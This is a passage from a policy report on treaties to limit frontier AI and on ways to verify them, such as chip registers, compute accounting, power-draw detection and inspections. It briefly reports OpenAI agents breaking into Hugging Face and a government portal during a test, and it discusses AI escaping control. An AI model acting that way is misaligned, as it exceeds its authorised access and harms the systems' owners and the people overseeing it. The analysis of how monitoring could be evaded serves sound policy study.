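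| **Civilian value** | Very high and growing | Moderate; about 9 percent of the world's electricity | Very high for the underlying biology | Moderate, with substitutes |
| **Number of actors** | Two leading countries and a handful of companies | Nine armed states | Potentially any state and many laboratories | Few producers, users everywhere |
| **Ease of copying** | Training is hard; copying finished weights is trivial | Hard | Easy; microbes multiply | Moderate; the chemistry is old but needs a factory |
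| **Danger to the owner** | Disputed; possibly extreme | High if an enemy retaliates | High if an agent escapes or spreads | Slow, and shared by everyone |

Before and during training, AI most resembles nuclear technology because it needs rare equipment in large facilities, but it looks more like biology once someone publishes or steals the model's weights.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

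Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, compare AI to nuclear weapons but accept three differences that Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison described in 2023. Private companies lead in AI, whereas governments built the bomb. AI is also digital, and it changes much faster than nuclear weapons did.

The role of companies seems the least serious of these problems. Chemical companies made CFCs, and governments regulated them through ordinary national law. But companies make inspections harder, because inspectors might learn trade secrets as well as military ones. For this reason, the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

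It matters much more that AI is digital, because a government can lock up plutonium but can't recall published weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) reply in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that training a frontier model still takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that few companies can make. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need almost 500 years for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP if each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

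This is a good reply as long as dangerous models need that much compute. Better algorithms reduce the amount needed every year, so Scher and colleagues would restrict some research. No nuclear treaty has had a comparable problem, because the amount of plutonium in a bomb has not shrunk year after year.

AI's rapid progress is a problem for negotiators. The INF talks took seven years. In 2019 the best language models had trouble staying on topic for a page, and seven years later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. But negotiators can be quick when leaders want a result. The Washington naval conference opened in November 1921 and produced its treaty in 12 weeks.

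Fujimoto and Benz also object that no instrument can show whether an AI system will do harm, whereas nuclear inspectors rely on physical readings that any trained expert can check. Researchers who study the inner workings of models can't yet give evidence that all experts would accept. This is a strong objection to any treaty that bans "dangerous" models and leaves inspectors to decide which ones those are. It is much weaker against a limit on chips or FLOP, which concerns physical machines, but such a limit is crude because a model's size is only a rough guide to its danger.

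In one respect, AI might be easier to limit than nuclear weapons. A bomb in a silo poses little threat to its owner, whereas an AI system that escapes control could harm the country that built it as badly as any other. Scher and colleagues therefore see the race as a collective action problem, in which everyone would be safer if everyone stopped. Gan adds that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and that both conditions would hold for a pause between two leading AI powers.

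A shared danger helps arms control only if governments believe in it. Governments could see what the bomb had done to Hiroshima, but the danger of losing control of AI is still in dispute. Even a visible danger may not be enough. In 1979 an accident in the Soviet biological weapons programme killed Soviet citizens in Sverdlovsk, and the government covered it up and continued the programme.

### Which treaty fits which AI problem

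A limit on the number of large data centres, or on each country's compute, would most resemble the Washington Naval Treaty. Data centres are big, expensive and hard to hide, so each side could count the other's without inspectors. But they can be built faster than battleships could, so each side would have less warning. Finke cites one frontier facility that took about four months to build, and a plan to build a larger one in 12 months.

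Counting buildings is not enough to verify a limit on what chips are doing, so the INF Treaty is a better model. Its negotiators succeeded when they stopped asking for access to everything and looked for a device that could check one fact. The equivalent for AI would show whether a group of chips is training a very large model, without revealing the model, the data or the customers. START I is a useful guide for routine visits to declared sites, but its sampling would not find a lone secret project.

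The misuse by small groups of models whose weights anyone can download most resembles the problem of biological weapons. Governments could agree to ban such misuse and might strengthen the taboo against it, but they would probably not detect most violations. A rule against publishing the weights of the most dangerous models would be easier to enforce, because it applies before others have copies.

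The Baruch Plan is the closest precedent for proposals to put all superintelligence research in one international laboratory. These proposals would raise the same dispute over whether the leading country should give up its lead before or after its rivals admit inspectors. Smaller, simultaneous steps by both sides would reduce the risk of going first, but neither the United States nor the Soviet Union offered this in 1946. The nearest precedent for stopping more countries from reaching the AI frontier is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has caused resentment by dividing its members into those allowed nuclear weapons and those forbidden them.

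Common safety standards for the whole industry would most resemble the Montreal Protocol. Trade in chips could play the role that trade in CFCs did, as in Belfield's plan. But companies gave up CFCs quickly because they had substitutes to sell, and nobody yet knows how to build AI that is as capable as the frontier models and demonstrably safer. If researchers found a way, an agreement would be much easier to reach, because governments would no longer have to ask companies to give up their best product.

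## Draft agreements to limit frontier AI

Research and campaign groups, not governments, have written the most detailed drafts of an agreement to limit frontier AI. Scher and colleagues published one in November 2025 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. The draft's 15 articles would stop general-purpose AI from becoming more capable until developers know how to build superintelligence safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

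### What the MIRI draft would forbid

Under the draft, nobody could use more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train a new model. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval, and smaller ones would not. By the usual rule of thumb, training a model with 20 billion weights on 8 trillion tokens takes 9.6 × 10²³ FLOP, just under the limit. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would have exceeded it.

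Companies could keep running their existing models, including the 50 to 100 that had passed the compute limit by mid-2025. Many of those have public weights, so no treaty could remove them. But developers could add no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to an older model. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they chose to limit compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the limit low to leave a margin for error.

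To enforce a limit on FLOP, governments have to know where the chips are. Each country would have 120 days to find every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips and gather these clusters into declared sites that inspectors can enter. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, but the owner of a small cluster might have to move it to a shared site and use it remotely. Clusters too small to register could not do much computation, since even 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, under fairly generous assumptions about speed.

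The draft would also ban research on better ways to train general-purpose models, on spreading a training run across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Funding, teaching or publishing the most dangerous of this research would be illegal too. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and many of them could probably learn to do the banned work. In the United States, such a ban would also face a constitutional challenge. A 1946 law makes information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone, even a private citizen, creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the law violates freedom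 of speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have settled it.

### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would run the agreement, with the United States and China as its only members at first. It would decide by consensus. A technical body would do the daily work. In an emergency, its director could change the FLOP limits immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

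American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve every training run above 10²² FLOP anywhere in the world. A Brazilian university would need permission from Washington and Beijing for a run of 10²³ FLOP. Brazil could suggest amendments but not vote on them, and if it stayed out of the agreement, members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips. The objection that global governance lets outsiders rule a people seems to apply much more to Brazil than to the United States, which would have a veto. Scher and colleagues defend the small Council by arguing that two governments can act faster than many, and they expect it to admit other powerful states later.

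The two vetoes also favour whichever government worries less about AI. If Washington wanted a lower FLOP limit and Beijing did not, the existing limit would stay.

Scher and colleagues don't expect anyone to sign the whole text at once, so they outline possible steps towards it. The American and Chinese leaders would first make a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals or elections. Their officials would then set up secure channels, confidentially brief each other every year on their most important systems, and give notice of large training runs. After that, the two countries would test inspection methods and negotiate binding limits. The last stage is to build superintelligence safely, so the draft postpones superintelligence rather than banning it permanently.

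### The costs its authors accept

The paper admits that its agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors, and hurt industry and financial markets. It also admits that governments could abuse the agreement. Keeping a register of chips, monitoring training runs and tracking researchers would give a state tools it could use for repression.

They answer that the present course is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence, and between one and ten people might then control it. This is a good answer to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. But the authors doubt that anyone could control it with present methods, so their main argument for the agreement has to be the danger of extinction.

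The United States would keep its lead at first, because American companies could go on using their existing models, which are far above the limit, and have many more chips to run them on. But they could not build better models, and other countries could reach the limit quite cheaply. A thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month.

### Plan A and a 20-year ban

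*AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, describes a less drastic agreement called Plan A. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, heads the project. Its previous scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In their scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 if the American and Chinese governments had not acted.

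The two countries reach a deal in 2029. They stop all AI research that needs a lot of compute for about six months, a pause that the supplement *ai 2040 transparency plan* compares to MIRI's proposal. Development then resumes under common rules until AI is about as capable as the best human experts. In 2035 the countries pause at that level to work on safety, and in 2040 they resume development and continue to superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, one of the authors, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

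Kokotajlo and colleagues rejected a complete and permanent pause for two reasons, according to a reader's digest, *Executive summary*. Such a pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades, and the race would then resume, perhaps in a worse political climate. And the longer the pause lasted, the more likely a secret project would be to succeed.

Plan A would also reverse the MIRI draft's approach to research by requiring companies to publish all of it, so that each government could see what the other's developers were doing and outside scientists could check safety claims. Dozens of companies around the world would catch up with the leaders. The two powers would also place their data centres so that either could destroy the other's compute but would lose its own as a result.

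A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that Plan A is only half an agreement because it explains how governments would watch and deter each other but hardly explains how they would make decisions. A more sympathetic essay, *total research transparency would be nice*, presents publishing research as the main way they would settle on rules. Publication would give governments the same facts, but if American officials thought a new training method was dangerous and Chinese officials thought it was harmless, somebody would still have to decide whether companies could use it. The MIRI draft has a procedure for such decisions, though it often ends in deadlock.

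*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the London campaign group ControlAI, would explicitly ban anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. States would first pass national laws against superintelligence, AI that can break out of its environment and AI that improves other AI. A treaty would then limit compute and set up an international safety commission, and a joint laboratory would study how to build powerful AI that people can control. The ban on AI improving AI would affect companies immediately if Amodei is right that this has begun across the industry. The ban would also be hard to define, because ordinary programming assistants already help engineers write the code that trains new models.

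| | MIRI draft | Plan A | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who joins** | The United States and China, then as many states as possible | The United States and China, then the other major powers | States pass national bans, then join a treaty |
| **What it bans** | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research on better general-purpose AI and AI chips | Secret AI research; AI above the level of top human experts until 2040 | Superintelligence; AI that improves AI or can escape its environment |
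| **What stays allowed** | Existing models, small training runs, AI for particular uses | Supervised development up to the expert level, by many companies | AI whose developers can show that it is safe |
| **When it ends** | No fixed date; when states judge superintelligence safe to build | Superintelligence from 2040 | After 20 years, if scientists have learned to control more powerful AI |

### How an agreement would end

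A government that gives up so much will want to know for how long. In July 2026 Finke looked at how earlier treaties handled this and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their terms mostly cover how a dissatisfied member can leave.

Finke distinguishes three kinds of exit. A *relaxation condition* is a test that, once met, lets the parties raise the limit on compute. A *termination condition* ends the agreement altogether. *Withdrawal* lets one state leave while the others remain bound.

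A good relaxation condition should meet four criteria. It should accurately track the real danger, even when companies try to game it. Everyone should be able to verify whether the parties have met it. It should also preserve each state's sovereignty and have a precedent in earlier treaties. Finke suggests ranking accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent.

Finke grades seven possible conditions for ending the restrictions, and none scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race. If the parties instead waited for a period without serious AI incidents, a group that wanted to keep the restrictions could cause an incident on purpose, and a good record with weak models would be little evidence that strong ones are safe.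 Waiting for a single global AI project would require governments to create an institution that might become more powerful than any of them.

Progress in safety research is the most accurate condition for relaxing a treaty's limits, but it is hard to measure. Finke gives the example of a system whose developers paid testers to make it produce harmful answers. In 3,000 hours, no tester found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found one within five days. A treaty that had relied on the first test would have relaxed its limits too early. A council of experts could make a broader judgement, but governments might not accept how it weighs, for example, mass unemployment against the risk of losing control of AI.

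Finke therefore recommends limiting compute at once and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing the limits. A new organisation would spend five years working out these conditions. If the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume development can refuse every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to run out. The MIRI draft has no end date, so a government that wants to keep the limits can refuse to relax them. Finke's plan should be easier to sign, but the MIRI draft gives more protection if safety research takes longer than five years.

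The drafts also differ on withdrawal. Finke would let a state leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events justified it. He bases this figure on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement buys enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once would be free to respond before the outsider was ready. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of reaching the frontier.

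Four months' notice is short, at the 28th percentile in a sample of 86 international agreements. It also gives the remaining members little warning if the departing state is the danger, since a member that already had large data centres could begin a forbidden training run on the day its notice expired. Scher and colleagues, who worry more about this case, require 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters so that it cannot race to build advanced AI after leaving.

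### Whether governments would sign

The obvious objection to all three plans is that no leading government wants them. Scher and colleagues concede that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They expect this to change once leaders understand the danger, since even a 10 percent chance of extinction should be enough to persuade them. The events of 2026 only weakly support this prediction. Trump rejected a slowdown even after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government portal. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September looks like an early step on MIRI's path, but it places no limits on AI.

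Kokotajlo and colleagues think Plan A is "plausible enough to aim for", a weaker claim than predicting that it will happen. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it.

Poor odds are a better argument against relying on a treaty than against drafting one. In the scenario, governments rush out a crude deal after a series of alarming events and improve it later. Real governments in such a crisis would have little time to work out what a chip register should contain, and a bad improvised treaty could do lasting harm.

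### What a halt would cost

Better AI might speed up medical research, and people will die during a long halt whom it could have saved. Suppose a 20-year halt would cut a 10 percent risk of human extinction in half. With about 8 billion people alive, that saves 400 million lives on average, or 20 million for each year of the halt. About 60 million people die each year, so faster AI would have to prevent a third of all deaths, every year, to make the halt a bad bargain. If the original risk is only 1 percent, preventing one death in 30 is enough. (This counts only people alive today. Including future generations would make the case for a halt much stronger.)

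The objection depends mostly on how large one thinks the risk is, and experts disagree. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, but most gave a lower figure.

Plan A would give up much less, because AI would go on improving for most of the period. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Rodriguez and Cox, presenting a podcast episode on the plan, describe economic growth as still "roughly doubling every year" under it. That remarkable forecast depends on AI being about as useful as the plan assumes.

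### A limit that weakens every year

The most serious technical objection is that a fixed limit on compute allows models that are more dangerous each year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to reach today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years.

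Governments could keep lowering the limit, but they would also have to lower the number of chips people may own without registering them. A threshold of 16 H100s would fall to a single chip in about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong even if it were. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

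This is why the draft restricts research, but the restrictions would have to work very well. For 10²⁴ FLOP to take 20 years to become as useful as 10²⁶ FLOP is now, the yearly improvement would have to fall from a factor of 3 to about 1.26, which means preventing roughly four fifths of normal progress. The limit on compute would help, since researchers need large experiments to discover and test many improvements. But a small group with a good idea and ordinary hardware would be very hard to find.

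Plan A relies on openness instead. Regulators would steer companies towards improving their models through larger training runs, which are easier to see than new algorithms. Companies would also have less reason to look for a better algorithm if they had to share it with every competitor. That last expectation seems too optimistic, because researchers have often shared their best ideas voluntarily, as Google did with the transformer in 2017. Publication is also irreversible, and anyone could use a published method to improve models whose weights are already public. But a secret project would gain little advantage from ideas that everyone else had too, and the legal companies would have far more compute.

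A third option is to reduce the supply of chips. If governments closed chip factories and destroyed existing chips, a state that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild, according to Scher and colleagues. They decided against this option because the world would lose the use of the AI it already has.

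## How compliance with limits could be checked

The MIRI draft would let companies keep most of their chips and go on running existing models, so each government would need to know what the other's chips were doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four checks. The inspecting side has to confirm that:

- the chips really did the work that their owner declared;
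- that work obeyed the rules;
- the declared data centres did no other work on the side;
- there are no hidden data centres.

A government that wants to cheat has to get past only one of these checks, and it will choose the weakest. Perfect inspections of known data centres are worth little if a rival can build a secret one. In practice, the checking would take roughly six steps:

| Step | What it can detect | What the inspector learns | How ready it is |
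|---|---|---|---|
| Declare chips and sites | Nothing by itself, but any unlisted cluster becomes a violation | Where the chips are and how many | Could start now, under domestic law |
| Compare with production and sales records | Missing or smuggled chips | Who bought what | Mostly possible now; weaker for chips already sold |
| Inspect data centres | Chips that someone has added, removed or swapped | Layout, equipment and security | Possible now, with enough staff |
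| Establish what the chips compute | Forbidden training at declared sites | Anything from a power reading to the full code and data | Possible now with full access; discreet methods are designs or early experiments |
| Look for undeclared sites | Large hidden data centres | Possibly unrelated military and industrial secrets | Long practised for other weapons; unreliable for small clusters |
| Monitor research | Large secret projects | What researchers do and whom they work for | Interviews possible now; nobody knows how well they would work |

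### Why the draft stops at 16 chips

How closely governments have to look depends on how fast a hidden cluster could break the rules. A chip like Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. During training it spends much of its time waiting for data, so suppose that it achieves 40 percent of this. Sixteen such chips then deliver

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second

At that speed, a training run of 10²² FLOP, the size above which the MIRI draft requires approval, takes about 18 days. A run at the draft's outright limit of 10²⁴ FLOP takes 100 times as long, or about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate one week and two years for these runs because they assume 50 percent efficiency and less precise arithmetic that runs twice as fast.

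Larger clusters are much quicker, but they are also easier to find:

| Chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How hard to find, according to Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Challenging |
| 100 | 3 days | 10 months | Starting to become difficult |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 1 month | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

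If governments monitored only clusters of 1,000 chips or more, someone with 900 chips could finish a forbidden training run in about a month. A threshold of 100 would still allow such a run in less than a year, using about $3 million worth of chips. A threshold of 16 would make a single hidden cluster too slow to be much use for training a new model.

Limits on further training of existing models would be harder to check. The draft allows developers to add only 10²³ FLOP of training to such a model, which 16 chips could do in six months. Someone who had downloaded a strong model could therefore use up the whole allowance without owning a cluster large enough to require registration.

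The draft gives countries 120 days to find every cluster above the threshold, which seems optimistic. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues set a looser timetable, in which governments register the largest clusters on the first day, clusters of 1,000 chips by day 10, clusters of 100 by day 100, and clusters of 16 only in the second year. These dates roughly match how long a cluster of each size would need to reach 10²⁴ FLOP under their assumptions, so governments would find each cluster at about the time it became dangerous.

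### Counting the chips

Each country would start by listing its own chips. Scher and colleagues want a register of the location, type and number of chips in every cluster above the threshold, with serial numbers where possible. Countries would update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the register until officials had certified its destruction. Otherwise, a country could report working chips as broken and use them elsewhere.

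A government that plans to cheat will also lie on the register, so inspectors would compare the register with the records of the companies that made and sold the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and two or three companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need, so inspectors at their factories could follow each new chip until it reached a declared site. Partly for this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres.

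The sum is simple:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips found at declared sites

Whether inspectors have accounted for enough chips depends on the number missing, not the percentage. If records show that manufacturers have made 10 million chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them, 100,000 are still missing, and together those could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in seven hours.

Chips already sold are therefore the biggest problem at this stage. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The Chinese government may not know where they all are, so American inspectors would find it hard to tell whether a gap in its register meant that it was cheating or merely that it had not caught the smugglers. China is also building up its own chip industry, so more and more of the records would come from the country under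 inspection.

New chips could help by reporting where they are. A chip would reply to signals from servers in known places. Because nothing travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. If the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. This would reveal only a rough location, and no inspector would have to enter the building. But each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send false replies from somewhere else. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a competent government would take two to five years to develop. Existing chips would need a software update, which their owners could decline to install.

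### Inspecting data centres

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, rates physical inspection of chips as "currently deployable" and finds that no other method comes close in simplicity or precedent. Inspectors would compare serial numbers with the register, then install cameras and seals to show whether anyone moved chips between visits.

The survey's main reservation about inspections is that they take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring. Scher and colleagues therefore want countries to gather small clusters into fewer places, perhaps within 12 hours' travel of an international airport. The survey also mentions a four-level scheme for auditing AI companies. The top level combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and the destruction of sample chips to look for tampering, but the scheme's designers say it isn't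 yet feasible.

The MIRI draft would allow lighter inspections at sensitive sites such as military data centres, with more automatic monitoring and less access for foreigners. Armies would probably reject anything stricter, but lighter inspections would also make these sites the obvious place for a cheating government to hide a forbidden training run.

Inspectors can't tell what chips are computing by counting them. If they can't establish this some other way, the draft requires the owner to turn the chips off. Confirming that a chip has no power is much easier than working out what it is doing, but the owner can't use the chip while it is off.

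### What the chips are computing

An owner might claim that a data centre spent the month answering customers' questions when part of it was training a new model. One way to detect this is *compute accounting*. The owner logs what every chip did, and inspectors check the log by choosing some of the declared jobs and running them again. Both sides can then see whether there is enough unexplained chip time for a violation. This idea goes back to a 2023 paper by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, which Scher and Thiergart cite.

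The larger the data centre, the more exact the log has to be. A thousand chips can do about 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If inspectors can account for 95 percent of that, the unexplained remainder is 5 × 10²² FLOP, a twentieth of the MIRI limit. With 100,000 chips, the unexplained 5 percent would be five times the limit. Inspectors there would have to account for about 99 percent to rule out a forbidden run in a single month, and more if the owner could spread the run over several months.

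Inspectors could re-run a random sample of the recorded computations instead of all of them. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that if one record in 1,000 is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records there are.

Re-running AI computations to check records has two practical problems. The same computation can give slightly different results each time, so inspectors have to tell harmless variation from a false record. They also need a data centre that both governments trust to do the re-run without leaking the owner's model. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order".

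#### Slowing down the connections

Inspectors could also make large training runs impractical by limiting how fast chips can communicate. Scher and Thiergart consider this especially promising. In their example, a group of 128 chips has fast internal connections but only a slow connection to the outside. The group could still run a model and send text to customers, but it could hardly join other groups in a training run.

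Suppose the outside connection carries one gigabit a second. Training a model with 100 billion weights on several groups could mean exchanging 200 gigabytes after every update, which would take 27 minutes. Sending the data for a run with 100,000 updates would take five years. By contrast, sending 50,000 tokens a second to customers, with 200 bytes of packaging around each, would use only about 8 percent of the connection.

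Limiting communication between groups of chips needs only small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors never have to see any code. But a group of 128 chips could still perform 10²⁴ FLOP on its own in less than eight months. Researchers are also finding ways to train models with much less communication, which is why MIRI's draft agreement would ban that research.

#### Measuring the electricity

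Training a model and running one draw power in different patterns. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought it would probably be difficult to tell them apart by power use if a government tried to hide the difference. Experiments in 2026 suggest it can be done, at least on a small scale.

The preprint *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a test with a sensor clamped around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip. Kimpson recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a model. A program learned from these recordings what permitted work looked like and raised an alarm at anything different. Kimpson gave the program no examples of training, so it did not depend on guessing how a cheat would disguise training.

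Kimpson tried five ways to disguise training, such as alternating it with permitted work. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained training. When he ran it continuously for a day, it caught all 188 hidden bursts of training, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

Two other teams had trained programs on examples of both kinds of work. According to Kimpson, these programs were right 97 or 98 percent of the time in ordinary conditions, but they detected less than half of the training when it was disguised in certain unfamiliar ways.

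The method's weak point is the first recording, because inspectors have to make it on the owner's chips. They also use some recordings of permitted work to decide how unusual a signal must be to raise an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of those recordings, the program no longer detected one kind of hidden training at all. It raised no extra alarms, so the inspectors would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to watch the owner closely while recording.

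The test conditions were also far from those of a real data centre. Kimpson used one chip and a model with 168 million weights, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, and did not test an opponent who keeps adjusting the disguise until it works. At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 an hour, so inspectors would have to combine readings from many chips before investigating.

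#### When running a model is the danger

All these methods are meant to separate training from running, but a model can also become more capable when it runs. It often gives better answers with more time to work on a question, and many copies can work together. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, and a limit on training would not have stopped them.

Scher and colleagues accept that checking whether a company is training a new model is much easier than checking whether an existing model is doing something dangerous, such as AI research. They thought this was tolerable in August 2025 because models then did not seem able to speed up AI research very much. That judgement already looks dated if Amodei is right that AI has begun to improve itself across the industry.

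Some training also looks much like ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, a developer runs the model on thousands of problems, then adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Most of the computation goes into running the model, so slow connections would hinder this kind of training less, and the power readings might be harder to interpret.

Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a model's weights inside one secure data centre and closely monitoring everything that happens there. This could work for a company's newest model, but not for the dozens of capable models whose weights anyone has been able to download.

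### Looking for hidden sites

The larger a secret data centre is, the harder it is to hide. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use 70 megawatts before counting the cooling. A site like that needs large power lines and its own substation, and it gives off heat that satellites can detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. A government might disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which uses a similar amount of power, but inspectors could visit the smelters.

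Sixteen chips use only about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car, so no satellite will find them. To find clusters of this size, governments would have to rely on sales records, informers and investigations of the black market.

Small clusters matter most if they can work together. Twenty hidden clusters of 16 chips each, costing about $10 million in total, would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months if being apart didn't slow them down, but in reality it would slow them quite a lot. The draft also treats chips connected to do a job together as a single cluster, so the owner would be breaking the rules from the start, although somebody would still have to find the chips.

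A government that suspects a particular building could ask for a challenge inspection, like those under the chemical weapons ban. The MIRI draft gives the host country 24 hours to open the site, and during that time inspectors can search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year.

However, the draft's Executive Council must approve every challenge inspection by consensus, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. The country under suspicion also has a say in who joins the inspection team. These rules are a serious weakness in an agreement meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other, although a veto would look suspicious and the other government would still have its spies and satellites.

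#### People who talk

A secret project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any of them might report it. The draft would ban retaliation against whistleblowers and offer asylum to them and their families. Whistleblowers are much more likely to expose a large project than a small one. If each person on a project had a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 99 percent with 500 people and 18 percent with 20.

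Even 1 percent may be far too high in a country that punishes informers severely. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until 1989, although it employed tens of thousands of people. AI researchers might be more willing to talk if they thought the project could kill everybody, including themselves. But a government would choose its staff partly for loyalty, and perhaps also choose people who don't believe this.

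### Watching researchers

Inspectors would also have to check the MIRI draft's restrictions on research. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, and placing American and Chinese auditors inside organisations that might be tempted to continue the forbidden work. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interviews to prevent abuse.

The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 after the Soviet Union collapsed, is a precedent for watching over experts in this way. It helped keep former weapons scientists in peaceful jobs so that they would not sell their skills to other countries. An AI agreement would put many researchers out of work, and paying them to do something else may be more effective than threatening them.

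Training runs can also provide evidence of secret research. Under the draft, anyone who wants to use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP has to show inspectors all the code and data, and may use only methods from an approved list. An unfamiliar technique in the code would suggest someone had been doing forbidden research. Inspectors could also test the finished models. If models trained with the same amount of compute kept getting better, somebody must be improving the algorithms or the data.

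A careful cheat wouldn't submit a new method for approval. Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary computers could probably avoid detection. They estimate that only hundreds of people are critical to building frontier models, but that millions, perhaps tens of millions, have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Inspectors could keep track of the first group, but tracking the second would require the kind of mass surveillance that critics of these agreements fear.

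The interview programme also reveals more about individuals than any other step, because it records what people know, where they work and whom they talk to, rather than what a chip does, as a power sensor would.

### Six layers of checking

None of these methods is reliable alone, so Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. Their paper, which had not been through formal peer review when RAND published it in July 2025, draws on earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. It describes six largely independent layers:

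- *Security features inside the chips* could make each chip keep a trustworthy record of its work. They would show the most, but many existing chips are not secure enough, and neither government would want to trust features that the other's companies had designed.
- *Network taps* would copy the data that passes between chips, so that a secure computer could compare it with the declared work. Engineers could add some versions to existing chips.
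- *Sensors* would measure things like power use and check whether the declared work adds up to the expected total.
- *Whistleblower programmes* are simple and could start soon, but depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.
- *Interviews* with staff are also simple, but some people lie well.
- *Intelligence agencies* can work without the other side's permission, though they can't always show their evidence to anyone else.

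Each of the six layers could in principle cover all four checks. If each layer had an independent 50 percent chance of catching a violation, the violation would have less than a 2 percent chance of getting past all six.

Baker and colleagues find that the last three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. Those three alone would miss more than the one violation in eight that the same calculation gives, because all three depend partly on the same people. A team loyal enough not to report a project will be harder for spies to recruit and will probably also lie about the project in interviews. The technical layers are valuable mainly because they don't depend on anyone's loyalty. According to the paper, though, governments could probably get around them until researchers have made much more progress.

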